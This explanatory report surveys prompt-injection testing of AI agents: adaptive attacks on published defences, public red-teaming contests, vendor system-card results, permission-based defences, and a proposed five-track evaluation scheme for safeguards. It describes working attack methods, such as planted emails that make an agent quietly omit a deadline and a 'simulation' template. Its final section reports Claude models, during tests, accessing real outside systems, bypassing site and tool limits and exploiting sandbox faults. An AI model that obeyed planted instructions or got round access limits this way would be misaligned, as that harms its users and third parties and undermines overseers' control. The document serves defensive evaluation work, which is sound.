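AgentDojo's own attacks are a fixed set, and developers of defences soon learned to beat them. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, using attacks adapted to each one. The attack success rate was above 90% for most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

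Two of the defences only change the text around the outside material. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Against these two, the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive one.

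Four other defenses were filters. The adaptive attack beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful attacks resembled ordinary office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of harmless text.

MELON runs the agent twice, and the second time it replaces the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs, they probably came from the outside text. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time even when the attacker didn't know about the second run, and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

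In the AgentDojo tests, the attacker was a search program. One language model wrote candidate texts, another rated how close each came to working, and the program kept the promising ones to revise further. The rise from 1% to over 95% therefore reflects both the new attacker's ability to adapt to the defence and its much larger number of attempts. The test of layered chatbot filters suggests that repeated attempts account for a good part of such a rise.

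The search program attacking the filters also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a stranger sending Priya an invitation wouldn't get. Nasr and colleagues assume plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all, not how much effort that takes. This is a reasonable way to test a claim of security, but it doesn't show how many real attackers would make that effort. The researchers accept that filters can still stop unsophisticated attacks.

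Human attackers did better than the program. More than 500 people entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes, where they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it read their text. On a subset of scenarios that both attempted, the program succeeded in 69% and the people collectively succeeded in all of them. The failure of an automated attack, even an adaptive one, is therefore weak evidence of safety.

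### The public contest of 2025

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on the largest contest of 2025, in which almost 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts over a month against complete agents built on 22 models. Each of the 44 scenarios gave the agent simulated tools and a policy to follow. Participants could type an attack as the user or plant it in data that the agent would read. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke its policy in every scenario at least once.

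| Policy violation | Typed by the user, success (%) | Planted in outside data, success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8 | 29.8 |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2 | 36.8 |
| All violations | 5.7 | 27.1 |

Planted attacks succeeded nearly five times as often as typed ones overall, and almost nine times as often when the goal was a prohibited action. The difference can't all be attributed to the route, because participants chose what to attack and how, and the scenarios open to each route differed. The "all" row also includes a category that had only typed attacks. Still, planted attacks succeeded more often in every category that had both kinds.

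These are percentages of user sessions. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, so a reader has to know the unit before comparing these figures with those from another test.

The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, some of which hadn't been in the contest. With one attempt per scenario, the models broke their policies in roughly 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attempts, most models came close to 100%. Because the attacks had already worked on some model, these results are a fair approximation of what someone who collects published attacks could achieve, rather than a beginner.

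### A second contest, with hidden attacks

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest on the same platform that covered only planted attacks. It added the condition that the agent's final reply give the user no sign that anything had gone wrong. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails. A planted marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks complete, so the user misses the deadline.

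The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By type of agent, they were:

- 4.82% for agents that call tools, such as those for shopping or home automation
- 3.13% for computer use, where the agent reads screenshots and controls a mouse and keyboard
- 2.51% for coding agents

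This ranking doesn't hold for every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was weakest at computer use (16.2%, against 8.9% for tools), as was Opus 4.5 (1.1%, against 0.6%). The test's design may also have lowered the rate for coding. The coding scenarios used real transcripts of agents at work, which Dziemian and colleagues suspect resemble the models' safety training data.

The low overall rates offer limited reassurance because they count every attempt, including idle experiments. Participants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, and 12.8% of submitted attacks succeeded. The concealment rule also disqualified attacks that worked but left a trace. For these reasons, the drop from 27.1% in 2025 to about 3% isn't a measure of progress.

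The number of scenarios in which a model fails at least once is a better guide. In the 2025 contest, every model failed at least once in every scenario. In the later contest, Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of 37 scenarios after about 12,000 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37. The scenarios differ between the contests, but the Opus 4.5 result looks like a real improvement.

The attackers in this contest knew more than most real ones. They saw the conversation so far and knew which action they had to trigger, while a stranger would have to guess what Priya's assistant was doing and which tools it had. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound, but only for single-turn attacks. An attacker who can send a second email after seeing what the first one did might do better.

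### Where the attacks come from

The contest also helps explain why fixed attack sets mislead. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and tried each on all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A strong model can therefore get a perfect score on a test set gathered from weak models and still be vulnerable to other attacks.

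The organisers had good reasons to limit their public release to 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen but not on any of the closed models. Any of those closed models would therefore score close to zero on the public set. The organisers run the full set on request, and they gave the UK and US government AI institutes the complete data.

Some attacks needed only small changes to work in many scenarios. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Four people supplied the four most widely applicable templates, so all 63 versions of this one came from a few participants at most. One inventive person can therefore change a contest's success rate, and a month with few successful attacks is weak evidence that the next month will be similar.

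### Coding, computer use and the browser

Developers now publish some results of this kind in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. Anthropic reports separate results for coding, computer use and browser use against an attacker who adapts, and these results can differ widely. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never worked in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts, while a single attempt on a graphical desktop worked 17.8% of the time.

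The table's results for that model and two others come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The computer-use figures are for models using extended thinking, which means they reason at length before acting.

| Model | Computer use, one attempt (%) | Browser, no safeguards (%) | Browser, with safeguards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8 | 80.41 | 7.43 |
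| Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0 | 55.41 | 4.05 |
| Mythos Preview | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.00 |

The browser figures match whole numbers of scenarios out of 148 (80.41% is 119), while the computer-use figures are for single attempts, so the gap between them doesn't show that a browser is four times as dangerous as a desktop. Comparisons within a column are safer. For Opus 4.6, the safeguards around the model stopped most of the browser attacks, so a test of the model alone would have badly overstated the risk in the finished product. For Mythos Preview, the model itself stopped nearly all of them, leaving one scenario for the safeguards.

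Later models have mostly kept these gains. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5, released in June, scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests. For Claude Fable 5, which shares a system card with Mythos 5, Digital Applied (2026) reports an attack success rate of 0.41% in coding, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

The 2.09% is surprising because the figure for the older Opus 4.6 was 0%. The newer model may be worse, but a harder test is at least as likely an explanation. Anthropic changes its tests as models improve, and its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 mentions a new benchmark for prompt injection. Rates from different cards therefore can't simply be read as a trend. Comparing two models in the same card is more useful.

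Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 lists resistance to prompt injection as the area of largest gain in its agent safety tests, across all three surfaces. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack in 129 browser scenarios. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of such attacks, that result would be compatible with a true success rate as high as about 2.3%, so it isn't statistically distinguishable from Mythos Preview's one in 148. The scenarios also aren't a random sample of the attacks people will invent next year. The results are very good, but the headline overstates them.

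Anthropic released newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November. The results above come from a developer testing its own products, but there is one outside check. On a test by Gray Swan, the security company that ran both public contests, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

### One attempt and two hundred

The number of attempts matters about as much as the surface. VentureBeat reports that on the graphical desktop, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 rose from 17.8% at the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards on. The agent usually resists an attacker who tries once but usually fails against one who can try 200 times, so either figure alone gives an incomplete picture.

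Testers can't calculate one rate from the other. If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, the combined rate would pass 78.6% by the eighth attempt and be nearly 100% well before the 200th. The real rate rose much more slowly, presumably because attacks succeed almost immediately in some scenarios and never in others. Testers therefore have to measure the rate at several numbers of attempts.

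The relevant number depends on what the attacker can repeat. Priya would notice 200 strange invitations, but an attacker can rent the same assistant, make the 200 attempts privately and send her only the version that works. An attack on a public web page is repeated with every agent that reads the page. If the attack has a 0.5% success rate and 100,000 agents read it, about 500 of them will obey it.

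### Following an attack through an agent's workflow

All these tests measure whether an attack worked, but not where it got in or what stopped it. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure both on a research assistant made by NVIDIA. The assistant searches the web and the user's documents, summarises what it finds, refines the summary with further searches and writes a final report.

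The team inserted attacks at two points, the user's request and the text returned by a search. It then scored the assistant's output at three later points, on a scale from 0 (the attack had no effect) to 1 (it succeeded fully). The team ran 21 attacks in each of 22 scenarios and repeated every attack five times, for a total of 2,310 runs and 6,930 scores.

| Where the attack entered | Score after first summary | Score in final report |
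|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Search results | 0.38 | 0.17 |

At the first summary, the two kinds of attack look about equally serious. By the final report, the attacks from search results had lost more than half their effect, and the others had lost nothing. The refining and final stages each removed about a third. (The study calls these reductions of 68% and 65%, but those must be the shares that remained, since 0.38 × 0.68 × 0.65 is 0.17.)

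One explanation is that each rewriting keeps what belongs to the topic and drops what doesn't. That would remove a stray link from a report on cystic fibrosis but keep harmful material when the user's request made it the topic. But the two groups of attacks also had different goals. Most of those in the user's request sought unsafe content or personal data, while many of those in the search results tried to plant links, code or false claims. Ghosh and colleagues didn't test the same goals through both channels, so the difference can't be attributed to the channel alone. Testing matched goals would be an easy improvement.

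Ghosh and colleagues put the hostile text straight into the search results, deliberately skipping the usual step of writing a document that the search engine will find and rank highly. If an attack then fails, the tester knows that the model resisted it, not that the search engine missed the document. However, the scores only measure what happens once the assistant reads the text. They don't measure how often that would happen, which may be rarely for an unknown website.

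The scores are also rough, because GPT-4.1 did much of the judging and agreed exactly with human labels 76.8% of the time on 99 sampled reports. The assistant follows a fixed sequence of steps, and its tools can only search. An agent that can send email might cause harm at the first step, before any later stage can weaken the instruction.

Developers can still use stage-by-stage measurements to decide where to put a defence. The team added a rule to the final stage that prohibited links and phrases unrelated to the topic. In the scenarios where planted text had worked most consistently, scores fell by about half, but at least one attack in each scenario still succeeded fully. The team didn't measure whether the rule made the reports worse, for example by removing legitimate references.

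### Limiting what the agent can do

Because the model will sometimes obey the wrong person, other defences limit the consequences. Priya's assistant could have permission to read her calendar but not to send files, or software outside the model could require her approval before anything goes to a new address. Neither rule depends on the model detecting the attack. Dziemian and colleagues call for defences of this type because the same attack templates worked on many different models.

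CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, goes further. Negi and Beshane say it routes outside data through a separate layer so that the system can never treat that data as commands. To answer Priya's question, the system would first set the steps: fetch Thursday's entries, then list them. The invitation could affect what appears in the list, but it couldn't add a step that sends a file.

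These restrictions block or slow some legitimate tasks. Suppose Priya says, "Do whatever the plumber's email asks." The assistant can't settle the steps before reading the email, because this time she wants the email to determine them. The same problem arises whenever a coding agent follows the set-up instructions in somebody else's project. A strict system must refuse such tasks or keep stopping for approval, and people who approve 50 requests a day will probably stop reading the requests.

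Restrictions don't stop every attack either. The second contest's organisers deliberately chose harmful actions close to the agent's normal work. An email assistant needs permission to mark messages as read, so a permission check would not have stopped the attack on the contract deadline. Even an assistant that can only read can give its user a false summary.

Developers can also limit what the agent knows. Negi and Beshane built a program that removes passwords, keys and personal details from a shared screen before an agent sees it, so that a hijacked agent has less to leak. They tested it on 480 invented screens, which were displayed in a browser, degraded to imitate video compression and then read by text-recognition software. The program removed 91.8% of the sensitive items that were still legible, compared with 58.1% for Microsoft's Presidio, an existing tool. On three types of screen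 set aside for the test, it removed 97.4%.

On those screens, only 76.3% of the words needed for the task survived. An assistant that loses nearly a quarter of the relevant text will often be less helpful with a programming error, and some users would turn the protection off. Negi and Beshane deserve credit for measuring this loss, but they didn't test a live assistant or an attacker who adapts, so the 97.4% figure may not hold.

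One advantage of hard restrictions is that testers don't have to guess how clever the next attack will be. They can replace the model with a simple program that obeys every instruction it reads, then see what the rest of the system allows. If that program can't get Priya's file to a stranger, no rewording of the invitation will let the model do it.

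## Evaluation tracks for AI safeguards: a proposal and its objections

Developers could test an AI product's safeguards separately on each route an attacker might use, as the voice contests did with the telephone line and the microphone. Each route would have its own evaluation track, with its own threat model, data, rules and score. This proposal has five tracks: typed prompts, third-party content, sound and images that pass through real equipment, changed models, and combinations of these.

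The choice of tracks, the table that defines them and the product that illustrates them are new, and no laboratory has tried them. Most of the ideas behind them come from published work.

### Published ideas about routes and systems

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, lists three ways to reach a model's dangerous capabilities: sending requests through the ordinary programming interface (API), using a fine-tuning API to train the safeguards away, or avoiding both, for example by stealing the model's weights. A red team, a group of testers who play the attacker, then looks for weaknesses in all three. The list covers people who misuse a model themselves, so it doesn't obviously include attacks through a stranger's hostile web page.

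*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, a Scale AI paper by Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), distinguishes the model (a trained network), the product (an application built for some use) and the system (the product plus its monitoring, staff, users and surroundings). It argues that red teams should go beyond the model and attack the product as people use it, including its tools and the material it retrieves. It also describes different threats for chatbots, audio assistants, video generators and agents. For audio, it argues that tests with synthetic speech miss much of what a real attacker could exploit, such as tone, accents and poor sound quality.

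The general idea predates this proposal. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) asked that US guidance have red teams work in realistic deployment environments. This proposal applies that idea to routes instead of product types, because one phone app may have a text box, a microphone, a camera and access to its user's email.

### The five tracks

The numbers of hours and attempts in the table are illustrative. A real evaluation would set them from its threat model.

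| Track | Attacker | Point of entry | What they observe | Attempts allowed | Success measure | Claim a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed prompts | A user with an ordinary account | Text box or API, over many turns | Replies and refusals | 40 hours per tester | Harmful requests answered, by hours spent | Getting harmful help by typing takes at least this much effort |
| Third-party content | A stranger to the user | Web page, email, file or tool result | Replies from their own account, but not the victim's | 1, 10 and 200 | Scenarios in which the agent does something its user didn't ask for | Planted text rarely hijacks the agent on tasks like these |
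| Captured sound and images | A user or a bystander | Real microphone, camera or upload, with the product's own conversion | Replies, if they can see or hear them | 1 and 10 per device and setting | Harmful outcomes, and genuine inputs wrongly refused | The safeguards hold on the devices and in the settings tested |
| Changed models | A customer who can fine-tune, or anyone with released weights | Training data or the weights | Everything their own copy does | Unlimited, after a fixed training budget | Cost of getting harmful requests answered | Removing the safeguards costs at least this much |
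| Combinations | Any of these attackers | Two or more of these routes | Whatever those routes reveal | One shared budget of hours | Any of these outcomes | The combinations tried didn't work within the budget |

Testers have to set the pass mark for each track before they start. They should also report the results for each number of attempts. They should treat tests in which third-party attackers can see the victim's conversation as a separate, harder condition.

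Once a developer has released a model's weights, its safeguards will rarely pass a test on changed models because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a short fine-tuning run is generally enough to break them. The developer then needs a different argument, such as evidence that even the unprotected model can't give much dangerous help, which Shah and colleagues call an inability case. A fine-tuning API gives the developer more control by letting it screen the training data, but they warn that even harmless-looking data can remove safeguards.

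Testing whether a thief can steal the weights is a job for the developer's security team. But a thief with the weights can do whatever anyone with a released model's weights can, so the changed-models result also shows how much a theft would harm the public.

### An invented pharmacy assistant

Mortar is a hypothetical assistant for pharmacies. Staff can type questions, talk to it at the counter and photograph paper prescriptions. It reads suppliers' emails and places routine orders. Pharmacy chains can fine-tune a copy on their own records. Its safeguards are supposed to stop it from ordering controlled drugs that nobody asked for, disclosing patients' records or explaining how to misuse a medicine. A rival product, Pestle, has the same features.

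The scores in the next table are also invented. To make the tracks comparable, each score is the number of scenarios in which at least one permitted attempt succeeded.

| Track | Scenarios | Mortar, attacks succeeded | Pestle, attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed prompts | 600 | 12 (2%) | 60 (10%) |
| Third-party content | 200 | 36 (18%) | 24 (12%) |
| Captured sound and images | 100 | 9 (9%) | 10 (10%) |
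| Changed models | 50 | 40 (80%) | 10 (20%) |
| Combinations | 50 | 17 (34%) | 10 (20%) |
| All scenarios | 1,000 | 114 (11.4%) | 114 (11.4%) |

The two products have the same overall score, but most buyers should prefer one to the other. A pharmacy with trusted staff and a busy inbox should probably choose Pestle, since its main worry is email from strangers. A company that wants to put a typed question box on a public website, with no inbox attached, should choose Mortar. The difference between 9 and 10 successes in 100 could easily be chance, so it doesn't help either buyer choose.

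Mortar's 80% on changed models matters little to a pharmacy that uses the standard version. It matters more to the public, because somebody could open an account, fine-tune a copy and use it to get harmful advice. So the 11.4% combines harms to different people, caused by different attackers.

The average also depends on how many scenarios each track contains. If every track counts equally, Mortar scores 28.6% and Pestle 14.4%, so Pestle looks twice as safe. If the testers instead add 1,000 typed scenarios and average over all scenarios, and each product fails the new ones at the same rate as before, Mortar's score falls to 6.7% and Pestle's to 10.7%. Mortar now looks safer, although neither product has changed. Typed scenarios take the least work to write, so an average over all scenarios will tend to make products that resist typed attacks well look safer.

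### From five scores to a safety argument

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes five steps for deciding whether a model's safeguards are good enough:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, preferably with the attackers and assumptions in view.
2. List the safeguards.
3. Gather evidence that they work, and have outsiders collect or check it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
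5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and explain why.

The track table records the attackers and assumptions for each route before testing begins. The scores then form part of the evidence, but they don't replace the reassessments.

A "safety case" is a structured argument, based on such evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces a worked example, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, in which a hypothetical developer argues that its assistant poses no more than an agreed level of risk. The main attacker in the example is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

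Red-team members try to get useful answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many answers each person has obtained after a given amount of time. When the developer would normally ban an account, it tells the member and lets them continue, but adds to their recorded time based on how long a second team needs to get round the identity checks. The developer then estimates how much time novices would be willing to spend on causing harm, and uses this with the red team's results to calculate how much risk the assistant adds.

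Time is more useful than a percentage when one attacker has several routes, because a sensible attacker will choose the quickest. Suppose a malicious user needs 60 hours to get harmful help from Mortar by typing but only three by showing it photographs. The safeguards then cost that attacker three hours. In general, if T(r) is the effort that route r requires, the effort for attacker a is

E(a) = min T(r), over the routes r that a can use.

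Averaging the two routes would give 31.5 hours, which matches neither route. But the minimum applies only to routes open to the same attacker. For example, a stranger who can email Mortar can't switch to the camera behind the counter.

The example safety case covers assistants that people use through an API. One of its claims is that the tested safeguards are a conservative stand-in for the deployed ones. A developer that adds microphone input after the test needs new evidence for that claim, even if the filters stay the same.

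Evidence can also vary in quality between tracks. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) propose a rule for this in *AI Sandboxes*, where a sandbox is a bounded test environment with monitoring and controls. They grade each kind of evidence as absent, weak, moderate or strong, and a claim can be graded no higher than the weakest evidence it needs.

In one example, Singh and colleagues consider an agent that does well in two test environments with self-hosted websites and simulated tools. The tests support the claim that the agent can complete the tasks with the tools it had. A developer might also infer that the agent is safe to use with real accounts, but Singh and colleagues grade the support for that claim as absent, because the tests provide no evidence that permission checks would contain an agent with such access.

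Suppose Mortar's testers tested typed prompts thoroughly but used only one phone in one quiet shop for the captured track. Their evidence that Mortar is safe at the counter would be weak, and another 1,000 typed scenarios wouldn't strengthen it. The gap wouldn't affect a claim about typed questions alone. The grade measures how strong the evidence is, not how safe the product is, so Mortar's 80% on changed models could be strong evidence of a serious problem. Singh and colleagues also warn that their rule doesn't give a probability of safety, and that several strong grades don't prove a system safe.

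### Whether clean tests are good enough

Clean tests are cheap and easy to repeat. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that realistic tests of agents are especially expensive because they require building synthetic websites, virtual machines and simulated network traffic. A small developer might reasonably ask whether the money would be better spent on finding more jailbreaks.

Clean tests should stay because they are the best way to check every new version of a product quickly. But Singh and colleagues treat repeatability and correspondence with real use as separate properties, and a test can have one without the other. The simulated-room test for replay detectors was perfectly repeatable, yet detectors that did well on it did badly in real rooms.

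Testers can also make tests through a real channel partly repeatable. They can play 100 attacks at Mortar's counter, keep the recordings and give every later version the same files. If the attacks work about as often at the counter as they do as clean files, the team can use the clean files for routine checks and return to the shop when the microphone, app or model changes. If the results differ, the clean-file test is misleading. The recordings contain only old attacks, so testing against an adaptive attacker requires a new session in the shop.

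A more theoretical objection is that direct digital access is the worst case. An attacker who can send any file can send an exact copy of whatever the microphone would have recorded. A model that resisted every possible file would also resist every sound played in a room, so a captured track would be redundant.

That argument is logically correct, but testers can't try every possible file, and the attacks they design for direct entry may be quite different from what comes out of a loudspeaker, a phone camera or an image resizer. Some attacks depend on the conversion, like the pictures whose hidden instructions become readable only after software shrinks them. A tester could send the shrunken picture directly, but would first have to know that the attack exists.

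Testing with direct access can also overstate the risk. Compression defeated most of the attacks that made computer-use agents click in the wrong place. A direct test also leaves out defences in the channel, such as a check for virtual cameras or a pharmacist who notices a strange voice giving orders.

The objection is correct for some attackers. If Mortar's API accepts audio files, the captured track should let a malicious user upload them. The loudspeaker test then covers attacks by a customer at the counter, who has no account.

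Shah and colleagues recommend giving red teams extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser filter settings, because real attackers may put in much more effort. Wang and colleagues prefer realistic limits, including on how many queries an outsider can make before the provider blocks them. A tester can reconcile these recommendations by compensating for the difference in effort while restricting the red team to the channels a real attacker would have. For example, telling the red team how Mortar's filters work is a fair substitute for months of probing, but letting a customer at the counter upload files would test an attacker with different access.

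### Too many tracks, and developers who learn them

Five tracks, three levels of access and three budgets already make 45 results for each version of a product. Biometric researchers had the same problem with their maps of attack points. If nobody finishes reading a report this long, it is no more useful than a single average.

Most products need fewer tracks. A text-only chatbot with no tools, file uploads or fine-tuning needs only the typed track. Singh and colleagues consider a kind of evidence necessary if its failure alone would defeat the claim, which is a good test for what to include. They add that nobody may drop a necessary kind just because its grade is inconvenient. If Mortar's developer doesn't want to pay for the captured track, it can remove the microphone and camera, or stop claiming that Mortar is safe at the counter.

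Splitting a track further makes sense only when results on one part of it fail to predict results on another. The scheme groups sound and images because tests of both need to show whether a result holds on real equipment, but that judgement could be wrong, and the two might need separate tracks.

Developers will also tune their products to the tracks. A company that knows testers use a certain phone will make sure Mortar works with that phone. Every published test has this problem, and separate tracks may make it worse because developers will know exactly what to prepare for.

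Some of this tuning is welcome, since a developer who trains on recordings from real pharmacies to do well on the captured track has probably improved the product. Tuning becomes harmful when it improves results only on the test's own phones, voices or web pages. Singh and colleagues suggest using private or changing scenarios and reporting how much worse a system does on them than on the public ones. A large gap suggests that the developer has tuned the system to the public scenarios.

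A live red team is harder to prepare for than a fixed set of attacks. Shah and colleagues recommend keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two are less likely to share blind spots. In the example safety case, testers also keep looking for weaknesses after release by following black markets, social media and new jailbreak methods, and the developer updates its models with newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. If Mortar's developer worked that way, a score would describe the product only on the date it was tested, so buyers should ask for that date.

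### Attacks between tracks, and systems without a sensor

Any division into tracks can leave gaps, as ASVspoof's did for cloned voices played through a loudspeaker. A customer could hand Mortar's user a printed letter with instructions hidden in the small type. The letter reaches the model through a camera, but a third party wrote it, so neither the captured track nor the third-party track clearly covers it.

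The combinations track exists for such cases, but it can't cover them all. The four single routes allow 11 combinations of two or more, each with many variations. The testers should pick a few that the threat model makes likely, then give the red team some hours to combine routes as it likes. A pass shows only that this red team didn't find a way through in that time.

Testers can't calculate the combined rate from the single ones either, because one route can make the other more effective. A slightly blurred photograph, for example, can make a model more likely to follow harmful text. Multiplying Mortar's 9% for captured input by its 18% for third-party content gives 1.6%, but that would be right only if the printed letter had to get past two independent obstacles. In the invented scores, combinations succeed 34% of the time, more often than either route alone.

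A harder objection is that the biometric comparison doesn't fit much of modern AI. A typed prompt doesn't pass through a sensor, so the distinction between attacks in front of the sensor and behind it doesn't apply. A biometric system also has a fairly narrow task, checking that the right, living person is present, whereas Mortar has to judge open-ended requests. Its attacker may also be a genuine user with a genuine account.

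This objection is largely correct, and it limits what the scheme can borrow from biometric testing. The scheme can't reuse the biometric error rates, because a harmful request has no "genuine" version for the model to accept. Its rates also can't be expected to last as long as they do for masks, since anyone can rewrite a prompt in seconds. The scheme can still use the practice of stating what each attacker can reach and reporting the results separately, which doesn't require a sensor. The IBM team's map of biometric attack points included the matching program, and tampering with that program is the nearest equivalent of fine-tuning a model. The comparison is loose because some AI developers release their model weights publicly, whereas a bank guards its matcher.

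The typed and changed-models tracks rest on ordinary computer security more than on biometrics. The biometric evidence mainly supports the captured track and, to some extent, the combinations track. The case for testing third-party content separately does not depend on the biometric analogy, because a model that refuses harmful requests from its user may still follow harmless-looking instructions from a third party.

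### When a realistic test reaches real people

Realistic tests can harm people who never agreed to take part. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which the model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was standard in its cyber tests at the time, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in these tests.

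A supposedly closed test can also be open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to other organisations. The testers thought the pipeline was clean and had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet.

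Finding such mistakes afterwards takes a lot of work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records and found three of the incidents, but the search missed a set of records that contained the fourth. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude examined those more closely and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

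On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported milder cases from tests and everyday internal work. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and run commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw. It had also used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

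This is a drawback of the scheme, above all for the third-party track. The most realistic way to test Mortar's resistance to hostile web pages would be to let it browse the web, but that test is also the most likely to affect a stranger. A developer who follows Anthropic's decision has to use copies of websites, invented email accounts and simulated orders. Copies don't change from hour to hour as real sites do, and they may lack the login pages, payment systems and odd faults of those sites. Tests on them therefore give weaker evidence about real use, and the developer should grade that evidence accordingly.

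Copies are still good enough for most of the third-party track. The track tests whether planted text can hijack the agent, and the planted text in a copied page can be identical to the text in a real one. Testers can also own every website and inbox in the test and let the agent reach only those addresses. They need the live web mainly to learn how often an agent would come across hostile pages, and they could study that with a program that reads pages but can't submit anything.

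Other tracks carry smaller hazards. An attack played through a loudspeaker could activate a passer-by's phone, so the testers need a closed room. A fine-tuned model without safeguards is dangerous in itself, so the laboratory has to guard it or delete it.

In every track, testers need to check the boundary of the test environment while the test runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. In a review of recent internal evaluations, the company also found several faulty sandbox set-ups that models had used, though none led to a break-in to outside systems.

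A leak can also distort the test score. A model that reaches the internet during a test might find a published solution, and the testers would then credit it with an ability it hadn't shown. Singh and colleagues therefore treat damage to the evidence as a threat, along with damage to the outside world.

Better isolation would have prevented the four accidental connections, but not the nine runs at the UK institute, where internet access was part of the plan. A test that needs a live connection also needs narrow permissions, with software outside the model enforcing a list of the systems it may access.
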